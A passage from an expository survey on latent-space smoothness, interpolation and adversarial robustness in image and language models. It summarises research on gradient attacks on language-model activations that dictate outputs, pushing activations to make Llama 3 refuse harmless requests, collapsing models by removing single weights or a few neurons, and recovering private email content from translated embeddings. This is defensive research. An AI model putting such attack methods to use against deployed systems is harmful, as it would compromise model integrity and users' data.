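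More surprisingly, with ordinary prompts the whole path was over five times as long as the direct distance between the first and last picture. An average step covered more than a quarter of that distance, compared with a twentieth for each of 20 steps on a direct and even path. Some of the extra length is probably fine texture, which counts towards the distance even when the subject stays the same. The experiment didn't look for fractal boundaries, but it does show that interpolating through the starting noise of newer models is far from a steady change from one picture to the other.

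Choosing a better path is one way to repair interpolation. Lobashev and colleagues used their map to find shortest paths, but their average length in CLIP's latent space was 72.3, compared with 73.6 for straight lines, a difference smaller than the variation between paths. If a boundary separates the two endpoints, every path on the slice has to cross it.

The choice of distance measure can matter more within a GAN. In examples from StyleGAN2, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) found that straight paths passed through warped and ambiguous pictures. Paths that were short when measured by an ordinary classifier's representations were better, but still had fading and sudden changes of class. Using a robust classifier's representations instead made the paths smooth and kept the pictures coherent. Some apparent roughness in a generator may therefore come from using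 a fragile classifier to choose the path.

Other repairs change the generator. *Smooth Diffusion* adds a penalty during training so that equal steps in the noise make more nearly equal changes in the picture. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) combines a diffusion model with an encoder that gives each picture a more meaningful code. By perceptual path length, its interpolations between real faces were much smoother than those of a standard DDIM model, and it could also morph between bedrooms photographed from different angles. If the training pictures fall into separate clusters, though, the result of Datres and colleagues implies that a generator that still covers every cluster can have gentler transitions only if more of its codes produce hybrids.

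## Do language models also have continuous internal representations?

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, often of about 50,000. Unlike the brightness of a photograph, tokens can't be changed gradually, so no word lies a tenth of the way from "apples" to "bananas". But the model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there are infinitely many points between two such lists.

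Points between token embeddings are a harder test than interpolation in an image generator. The generator trains on codes drawn from all over its latent space, while a language model receives only the embeddings of real tokens as input during training.

### Halfway from apples to bananas

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, fed mixtures of token embeddings to six existing models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, without changing any weights. One prompt was "Are ★ red?", where ★ stood for a mixture of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". As the mixture moved from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". When asked whether ★ are a fruit, it answered "yes" throughout. When asked to repeat the word, it produced only tokens related to apples or bananas, so the mixture didn't simply correspond to a third fruit.

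Given the prompt "The most common colour for ★ is", Llama 3 answered "red" near the apple end and "yellow" near the banana end, but "green" in between. Gemma and Mistral did the same, and Gemma 2 did so in part. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

A simpler explanation is that apples and unripe bananas are both often green. In a made-up example, a model gives "red" 50% and "green" 40% for apples, and "yellow" 55% and "green" 35% for bananas. Averaging the two makes "green" the most likely answer at 37.5%, ahead of "yellow" at 27.5% and "red" at 25%, even if the model represents no new fruit between them.

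Averaging can't explain everything, however. Marro and colleagues also interpolated between 50 pairs of things, with four yes-or-no questions for each pair. In 21% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 5 percentage points above or below both of its endpoint values somewhere along the path. The transitions were also less even than "smooth" suggests. On average, the steepest part was about six times as steep as a steady change would be.

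### Half a token

The same researchers made tokens last for a fraction of their usual time. A language model combines information from different tokens by a step called attention, which takes a weighted average of vectors from the current token and those before it. Marro and colleagues gave each token k a duration dₖ and multiplied its weight by that duration:

output = Σ dₖ · exp(sₖ) · vₖ / Σ dₖ · exp(sₖ),

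where vₖ is the vector that token k contributes and sₖ is a score for its relevance. If every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. They also moved the tokens' positions closer together, so that a token of duration 0.5 took up half a place.

They then asked how many fruits are mentioned in "apple apple apple apple". As the durations shrank, Llama 3's most likely answer took each value from 4 to 1. A model that treated text as a row of separate symbols should have kept answering 4, since there were still four tokens. Across 200 counting questions, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than the single answer that a discrete reading predicts. When they shortened the steps of how-to tutorials and asked how many steps there were, the figure was 205%.

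The two percentages follow different counting rules. The first includes any number the model gave, while the second leaves out numbers larger than the true count and zero. The full results allow a fair comparison:

| Test | Extra distinct answers, any number | Extra distinct answers, plausible numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | 190% | 170% |
| Steps in a tutorial | 228% | 205% |

The result for repeated words follows partly from the method. In the formula, four identical tokens of duration 0.5 add the same amount to each sum as two tokens of duration 1, so we should expect an answer of about 2. The tutorials are better evidence because their steps differ, and halving the duration of four different steps is not equivalent to removing two of them.

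Arithmetic gave similar results. When Marro and colleagues shortened the duration of "13" in "The sum of 24 and 13 is", Llama 2 switched its prediction from 3, the first digit of 37, to 2, as though it were adding a single-digit number. Answers of this kind became the most likely at some duration in 87% of the usable sums. The figure was only 26% for Llama 3, perhaps because "13" is a single token in that model, with no separate digits to merge.

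Marro and colleagues conclude that the models treat language differently from humans, who have no notion of half a token. This complicates a simple version of the continuity view. We can judge whether a generated face could be a person's, but there is no right answer to how many apples are in four half-length "apple"s. The orderly answers show that the model's output varies gradually with its input, which a network can achieve without sharing our concepts.

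### Plateaus inside the model

Later layers of a language model work on a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated there instead of at the input:

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ only in the last token, and record the last token's activations after the first layer, A and B.
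2. Run the first prompt again, replacing A with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.
3. Measure how far the activations after the last layer move from their original values.

Between the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. With "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which mean nearly the same, it changed at a roughly even rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the latent space contains stable regions, where small changes have little effect on the output, and that prompts with different meanings lie in different regions. The gradual change in Marro and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this, because apples and bananas are fairly similar.

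The regions come from training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost evenly. The jumps grew sharper as training went on, and they were also sharper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. A path between two unrelated prompts typically crossed a single boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the network's units switched sign along it. Janiak and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

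Training may produce plateaus because later layers correct errors by pulling disturbed activations back towards regions that produce coherent text, as Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They compared natural activations with artificial ones that had the same averages and correlations, or the same values shuffled between texts. On the path between two natural activations they found a barrier, a stretch where the output changes especially fast, but they usually found none between two artificial ones. In the models tested, a natural pair had a higher barrier than an artificial pair at least 93.8% of the time.

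They inserted artificial activations partway through a model to see whether later layers would correct them. Natural activations normally grow in length from layer to layer. Many of the artificial ones shrank at first, but after more layers their growth approached the natural rate. This suggests that they had become more like natural activations, though a similar growth rate doesn't show that the model had recovered any particular meaning.

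That distinction matters because a correction can lead to the wrong region. Finlayson and colleagues found two neighbouring regions in Llama 3, one for complying with a request and one for refusing it. Pushing the activation of a single token into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request, though its reply was still fluent. As with the mountain and the lion in Stable Diffusion, both sides of the boundary give sensible outputs, and a small step across it changes which one we get.

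### Random and meaningful directions

An activation can move farther in some directions than in others before the output changes. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes earlier experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, in which moving an activation towards another real activation affected the output sooner than moving it in a random direction.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied this in six newer models, including Gemma 2, where they did find plateaus. They obtained meaningful directions from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated an activation towards such a direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the model had moved by a set amount. In Gemma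 2, directions for gender and wealth had more effect than random ones for most of the 30 test prompts, whatever the angle.

They also tested mixtures of two meaningful directions. Let x and y be the parts of a push along each direction, measured in units of the push that would leave the plateau along that direction alone. They found that mixtures left the plateau roughly where

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. A larger p means that a mixture of the two directions needs a larger push than either direction alone. Random directions gave a p of about 2, and meaningful ones about 2.3. Theories of superposition predict this kind of difference, because a network with overlapping features has to suppress interference while letting real features through.

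The difference is small, however. According to the formula, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure push, or about 5% larger for p = 2.3. If the model responded to each direction entirely separately, the mixture would have to be 41% larger.

Image classifiers also tolerate random noise better than deliberately chosen changes, but the comparison with adversarial examples is limited because a language model should respond when somebody changes "he" to "she" in its activations. A large response is worrying when the change has no relevant meaning.

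### Attacks on activations

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) used gradients to search for the changes to a model's activations that would most strongly push it towards a chosen continuation. The attack altered the activations of the first few tokens, just after the embedding step. The continuations were random tokens, which the model would not normally produce.

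An attacker who controlled the activations of one token in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights could dictate about 128 tokens of output exactly, with a success rate of 50%. Controlling twice as many tokens let the attacker dictate about twice as much output. One token's activations are 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Specifying 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes about 2,000 bits, so the attacker needs about 16 bits of control for each bit of output. This ratio stayed between 15 and 25 across the five Pythia models tested, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

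Fort sees this as support for the idea that adversarial attacks succeed because the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. Replacing input tokens is much less effective, because each token carries so little information. In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker had to replace about eight tokens to dictate one output token. Per bit of control, though, the two kinds of attack differed in strength by less than a factor of two.

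Fort's attack sets no limit on the size of the change, so the altered activations may lie far outside the plateaus that other researchers found. The results measure how much of the output an attacker can control, not how small a change would make the model err. An ordinary user can't make such changes, because typing only selects tokens. But Fort points out that some systems feed images or retrieved documents into a language model directly as activations, which would give an attacker a way to alter them.

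A search for small changes with large effects can find meaningful ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested directions that an optimiser had chosen to have the greatest effect on later layers. Earlier researchers had found that moving far enough along such directions changes a model's text in ways people can interpret. In ordinary image classifiers, by contrast, the most damaging directions usually mean nothing to people.

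### Losing a layer and losing a single weight

Language models can also tolerate heavy damage to their weights. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except when they lost the first layer, which was catastrophic. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial.

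Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream is partly responsible. Each layer only adds to a running vector, so deleting a layer removes its contribution and leaves the rest. But the contributions aren't independent. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that in five of seven model families, neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's additions.

Next-token accuracy can also understate the damage. If a damaged model agreed with the original on 95% of tokens, and its disagreements were independent, it would reproduce a 100-token answer exactly only 0.6% of the time. Many changed tokens would be harmless, but a single wrong step can ruin a calculation. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that models with a layer deleted or inserted scored zero on standard mathematics and programming tests, although they could still answer some multiple-choice questions.

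A much smaller change can do far more harm. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write. Removing one such "super weight" raised perplexity about a thousandfold and reduced accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Apple, whose researchers did the work, reports in its summary, *The Super Weight*, that removing thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm, even when some were larger than the super weight.

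The weight has such a large effect because it is in an early layer, where it produces one enormous activation that the residual stream carries through all the later layers. This activation lowers the probability of very common words such as "the", which would otherwise displace meaningful ones. So the residual connections that help a model keep working when a layer is removed also let a single weight affect every later layer.

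*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, not far from that of random guessing among all its tokens. Accuracy on a four-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, since a model can rank four given answers correctly even when it can no longer write.

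They saw no effect in five other models and conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they picked the weights in those models by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues' method looks for the activation spikes that a super weight causes. Ranking by size may have missed super weights in the other models.

*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) looked for spikes in four newer models with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, or experts. Three still produced coherent text after Wesel removed every suspected super weight. Removing three weights made the fourth, a Qwen3 model, produce gibberish. Those weights belonged to the three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had identified as the source of that model's extreme activations. Wesel suggests that spreading the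 work across experts usually prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable.

A language model's size alone doesn't protect it from small, targeted damage. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), Qin and colleagues tested 21 models and found that disabling as few as three neurons could make a model with 72 billion weights collapse. Performance broke down suddenly at a threshold instead of worsening steadily as more neurons were disabled. As with noise and attacks on images, a model can survive most damage of a given size and still fail when somebody chooses the damage carefully. But disabling neurons requires access to the model itself, whereas an adversarial example changes only the input.

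### Translating between models

Some language models turn a whole passage into a single vector, called a text embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Vectors from two such models normally can't be meaningfully compared, because the models use incompatible spaces. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless presents a way to learn a translation between these spaces without any examples of the same text embedded by both models.

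Their method, vec2vec, starts with two collections of vectors, each from a different model and a different set of texts. It trains networks that map both collections into a shared space and out again, with three main requirements. A discriminator, as in a GAN, should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. Translating a vector to the other space and back should return it to its starting point. Translation should also preserve the similarities between passages. Removing any one of these requirements reduced accuracy in their test to zero.

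To measure accuracy, they checked how often a translated vector was closer to the correct passage's vector than to any other. They used 8,192 candidates for the web questions and medical records, and 800 for the tweets. They had trained the translators only on web questions and passages from Wikipedia.

| Translation | Questions, no translation | Questions | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
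| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTE and Stella both build on an earlier model called BERT, and their spaces match well enough without translation. The first two rows are more impressive, because those models have different origins. If their spaces had no common structure, there would be no way to tell which vectors correspond in two unpaired collections. Jha and colleagues see this as strong evidence for a version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that large networks converge on the same representation of the world. The follow-up *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns the spaces with linear transformations.

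The shared structure has limits. Accuracy was much lower, from 0% to 72%, for translations to and from CLIP, which was also trained on images. Training the translators was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

Even perfect translation wouldn't show that the representations are robust. The test uses ordinary passages, and two models could arrange all of these in the same way while each maps a slightly altered passage to a position that doesn't fit its meaning. The match can also break down on unfamiliar text, as it did with the medical records, although the translator may have caused that failure rather than the models.

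Shared structure may help an attacker. Jha and colleagues recovered some information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails using only translated vectors, without access to the model that produced the original vectors. Shared structure could also help adversarial examples transfer between models, as it did in Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks.

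## How can one network have a smooth latent space and adversarial examples at once?

A smooth function has no jumps or sharp corners, but it can still be very steep. Suppose each of a network's ten layers stretches distances in a certain direction by a factor of 1.5, which is less than any of the upper bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for the layers of AlexNet. If the stretched directions line up from layer to layer, the whole network stretches distances in that direction by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The usual limit of 8/255 allows a CIFAR-10 photograph to change by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, which could then move the representation by about 100.

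If we made this change in 100 equal steps, the representation would move by about 1 at each step, and the label would change somewhere along the way. So the path from a picture to its adversarial example can be a smooth interpolation, much like the nearly straight lines that Goodfellow and colleagues recorded along the attack direction. Continuity only means that small enough steps have small effects. A robust network must also limit how steeply its output changes in every direction, and an interpolation tests only the directions its path takes.

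An orderly final layer doesn't make up for a disorderly earlier one. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) built on recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. If we rank the directions of the neurons' activity by variance, the variance along the nth direction is roughly proportional to 1/n. Stringer and colleagues, who made the recordings, proved that if the variance falls off more slowly than 1/n, the response can't be a smooth function of the picture. Nassar and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with a penalty that pushed the representation towards the 1/n pattern. The penalty made networks with one hidden layer significantly harder to fool, although they never trained on attacked images.

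They then took a network with three hidden layers and rescaled the second so that its activations varied equally in every direction. This made the network more fragile, and imposing the 1/n pattern on the last hidden layer did not fix this. The same change did help a convolutional network.

### Decoding a code and encoding a picture

Interpolation usually tests a decoder, while adversarial attacks test an encoder. A made-up example shows how differently the two can behave. Suppose every picture consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in all natural pictures. A decoder turns the code z into the picture (z, 0), and an encoder computes

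code = x₁ + 100x₂.

The encoder recovers the right code for every natural picture, and moving through the codes gives a perfectly even series of pictures. But raising x₂ by 0.05 changes the code by 5. No number of natural pictures would reveal this factor of 100, because x₂ is zero in all of them.

If a decoder's output changes very little when the code changes, its encoder may even have to be very sensitive to small changes in the picture. For example, if changing the code by 1 changes the picture by only 0.1, an encoder that recovers the code must change its output by 1 when the picture changes by that 0.1.

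Most of the evidence so far also comes from decoders and encoders that belong to different networks. StyleGAN has no encoder and an image classifier has no decoder, so a smooth latent space in StyleGAN doesn't contradict the existence of adversarial examples for a ResNet. A fair comparison requires interpolating in the classifier's own latent space.

### Different pictures with the same representation

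Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, made this comparison. Let R(x) stand for the activations in a classifier's last internal layer. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and searched for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

the distance between the altered first photograph and the second one in latent space. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the search easily brought the two representations close together, but the altered photograph still looked almost exactly like x₁. Sabour and colleagues had found the same weakness three years earlier.

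Engstrom and colleagues interpolated between the two photographs by mixing their representations in varying proportions. For each mixture, they started from a crossfade of the photographs and adjusted its pixels until its representation matched the mixture. With the ordinary network, the results still looked much like crossfades. The path through latent space was straight by construction, but it didn't correspond to any meaningful change in the pictures.

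The researchers repeated both experiments with a network trained on images altered by adversarial attacks. The search could now match the representation of x₂ only by making the picture look like x₂. The search succeeded even when it started from random noise or when x₂ showed an object outside the training classes. The interpolations looked plausible and had no ghostly double images. Raising the activation of a single unit made a recognisable feature, such as stripes, appear in the picture.

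One could not have predicted this difference from accuracy on ordinary photographs. On Restricted ImageNet, the ordinary network labelled 98.0% of unaltered photographs correctly and the robust one 92.4%. The ordinary network's representations can still be good for natural photographs, since finding an artificial picture with the same representation as a photograph doesn't show that another natural photograph has that representation too.

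A photograph has 150,528 values and the last internal layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048, so many pictures must share the same representation, even in the robust network. Robust training changed whether those pictures look alike. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that some networks give every picture its own representation and can recover the picture from it exactly, but interpolating between those representations doesn't produce meaningful pictures either.

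### A fragile classifier inside a smooth generator

An ordinary classifier can still be fooled when its images come from a good generator. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* studied searches for small, meaningful changes to an image that would alter a classifier's label, such as from cat to dog. StyleGAN2 generated every picture, so the searches could change only the latent code, not individual pixels. Earlier search methods still often produced a picture that looked like a cat but that the classifier called a dog.

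The new method lays out a chain of codes z₀, z₁, … between the original picture and a real example of the other class. It then adjusts the codes to minimise

½ · Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/Δt) · ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²,

where g is the generator, hₖ is layer k of a robust classifier, wₖ balances layers of different sizes and Δt is the spacing of the chain. Squaring the steps makes large ones costly, so the result is an even path that is as short as possible by the robust classifier's measure. Mathematicians call such a path a geodesic. Finally, the method pulls the far end towards the original picture while keeping the new label.

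The table compares five methods on pictures of animals. The semantic margin is positive when the final picture lies among real pictures of the new class in a robust classifier's feature space.

| Search method | What guides it | Label changed | Pixel distance | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Pixel distance | 98% | 0.73 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | The label alone | 92% | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | How the generator changes pixels | 96% | 1.32 | 0.03 |
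| RSGD-C | An ordinary classifier's features | 94% | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| New method | A robust classifier's features | 95% | 1.14 | 0.74 |

REVISE changed the label most often and changed the pixels least, but its pictures were the least like the new class. The margin favours the new method somewhat, because both rely on robust features. But the example pictures show the same pattern, and you clearly can't tell a real change of animal from an adversarial one by the label alone.

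### Errors on and off the data manifold

In the example with two numbers, every error lies off the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples for trained networks also lie off it. To know the manifold exactly, they generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For each adversarial example, they looked for the closest image that the same letter and font could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved it almost straight off the manifold.

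That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because we should expect almost any change to an image to leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. For a given letter and font, the manifold has only six dimensions, while the images have 784 pixels, so only about 9% of the length of a random change would lie along the manifold.

It is more informative to compare this with an attack that stays on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues used an encoder and a decoder to change the latent code instead of the pixels, choosing the change ζ that maximises

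L(f(dec(enc(x) + ζ)), y),

where f is the classifier, L its loss and y the correct label. Successful attacks of this kind were significantly harder to find, and they changed the image in ways people could interpret, such as removing the tail of an 8. As the number of training images grew from 250 to 40,000, the classifiers became more accurate and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes on new data, which more data reduces, while the off-manifold kind is a separate problem.

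Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested an extreme case of this in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using 60×60-pixel drawings of a single curve. The network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program generated 66 million drawings for training, and it could also recompute the correct answer after an attack changed the curve's shape.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
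| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Latent code, most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, Euclidean distance 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With random noise | Pixels, Euclidean distance 0.15 | 92.84% |

This network is a very clear example of reliability on the data manifold and fragility just off it. Its errors on the manifold also tend to be understandable. Of the drawings it got wrong without any attack, 53% were within a very small change of latent code from a drawing with the opposite answer, compared with 6% of all drawings. The pixel attack, by contrast, worked on almost any drawing, even when the answer was obvious.

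Training with random noise helped because it gave the network examples from around the manifold, but it helped less as the images grew. At 120 by 120 pixels, an attack with the same change per pixel reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. Ford and colleagues found that noise training also worked much less well on photographs, and Kindermans and Staats don't expect it to scale indefinitely.

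### Why training leaves the surroundings steep

Each hidden unit in a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a list of weights w. When training corrects an error on x, it changes w by a multiple of x. If no training image has a component in a particular direction, training never changes the weights in that direction, so they keep their random starting values.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this observation into a proof. Suppose the images have d values but leave ℓ directions unused, and k of the network's m hidden units are active for a given image. Then, with high probability, the slope of the output in the unused directions is at least

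√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the units are active and nine-tenths of the directions are unused, the slope is at least 0.47. They also proved that a single small change in the unused directions can flip the label of many images at once. Starting with smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training, makes the network more robust in these directions.

The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer. Its result about flipped labels also requires far more unused directions than hidden units, which limits a network for 32-by-32 colour images to about eight hidden units. The proof also requires that the images don't vary at all in the unused directions. Photographs come fairly close to this, since 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but they still vary a little in the others.

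In the proof, the steepness is left over from the random initialization. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training adds to it. They propose that the decision boundary first moves close to the whole data manifold, then bends slightly to form dimples that put each training image on the correct side. They saw both stages in small networks trained on points along a line or in a plane.

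Steep slopes make the second stage easier. Suppose a cat should score 5 and a nearby dog −5. If the score changes by 10 for each unit of distance from the manifold, the boundary has to pass 0.5 below the cat and 0.5 above the dog. If it changes by 100, the boundary only has to bend by 0.05, but an attacker can then cross it by moving the image just 0.05.

This would also explain why the perturbation that turns a cat into a dog usually looks like noise rather than a dog. The attack leaves the manifold at nearly a right angle instead of moving towards real dogs. Shamir and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the shifted-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. The altered images form a slightly displaced copy of the manifold, and a network that fits its boundary around this copy ends up with nearly the original network's boundary. They say this doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation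 based on non-robust features. But it would mean that the new network had recovered the old boundary without learning any faint pattern that real dogs share.

Other results show that adversarial examples don't have to leave the manifold. Networks trained on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres make errors on the manifold itself. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that approximately on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, and that they also worked well against networks trained on attacked images. But nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs, so an attack that stays on an approximation may still leave the real one. The synthetic curves are therefore better evidence about the mechanism, and we can't say what share of attacks on photographs it explains.

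### Can the geometry of a representation predict robustness?

If fragility comes from geometry, we should be able to assess a network by measuring how far attacks move its representations. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) tried this in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* on 48 small digit classifiers, 45 of them trained on attacked images. They compressed the representations to three dimensions and measured how far attacks moved each image, relative to the typical distance between two unaltered images.

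The defences ranked in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry. The networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under that attack, but their representations moved the most across all the attacks. At the largest attack budget, only 30% of the attacked images still had their unaltered version among their ten nearest neighbours.

The reversal comes largely from comparing unequal attacks. The ℓ∞ attack moves only the most sensitive pixel by the full budget and the others by less, while the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full amount. At the same nominal budget, an undefended network lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 23.2 under the fast gradient sign method. When every network faces the fast gradient sign method at the largest budget, the two rankings agree:

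| Training | Accuracy lost | Movement of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| On the ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| On the fast gradient sign method | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

The ℓ∞ training provides about a quarter of the benefit of training on the fast gradient sign method when measured by accuracy, but about half when measured by how far representations move. The two measures can differ because accuracy depends on whether an image's representation crosses the decision boundary, not on how far it moves. Ismalej and colleagues recommend reporting both. They used only one-step attacks and handwritten digits, so the results may not hold for larger networks.

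### How much of image space does a network call a cat?

All of these experiments start from a real image and look at what lies around it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead looked at everything a network would accept as a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images x with

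p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p is the network's confidence in that class. To collect samples from it, they started from images of pure noise, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1. A search modelled on projected gradient descent, but with no perturbation budget, then changed each image until the network's confidence in the class exceeded 0.9.

They collected up to a million samples per class and measured the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio is

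(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their jth main direction. If ten directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, it equals 10. If one direction carries nearly all the variance, it is close to 1.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, these two distances are almost equal. The second neighbour is typically about 7% farther away than the first in ten dimensions, but only about 0.14% farther in 500. Unless there are enormous numbers of samples, the method underestimates the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

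| Network and images | Values per image | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, network's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the two-nearest-neighbours estimate of dimension was about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the network's samples, which look like noise to people. Volume generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that there are exponentially many images that the network confidently classifies as cats but people don't. They call this exponential misalignment. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, a photograph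 of a dog must lie close to it, which would explain adversarial examples.

They modelled this last step with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a cube of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it shrinks steadily as d grows. With D = 3,072 and a low-dimensional ellipsoid, the squared distance is about 500. In their simulation, it fell to about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions. That is a Euclidean distance of about 7, which is still four times the 1.74 of a typical attack. The model explains why a set with more dimensions lies closer to other images, but it doesn't predict that adversarial examples will be as close as they are.

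CLIP has no fixed classes, so for CLIP the set contains all images whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues tried the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its set had practically the same number of dimensions as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", so the size of these sets doesn't depend on what the caption means.

The threshold of 0.6 complicates this result, because real photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple caption that describes them. White noise reaches about 0.25. CLIP's set for "cat" therefore leaves out nearly all real photographs of cats. The result shows how far a search can push the score, not which images CLIP would match to the caption in normal use.

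### The test on 18 networks

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and random images should lie farther from those manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 70%, the average participation ratio, a measure of the manifold's effective dimension, fell from about 3,060 to about 250. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from near zero to about 600. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

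In one of the most robust networks, with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and their participation ratios were 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and all of its samples looked like noise. But low-dimensional samples don't necessarily match natural images. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of the samples lined up with those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

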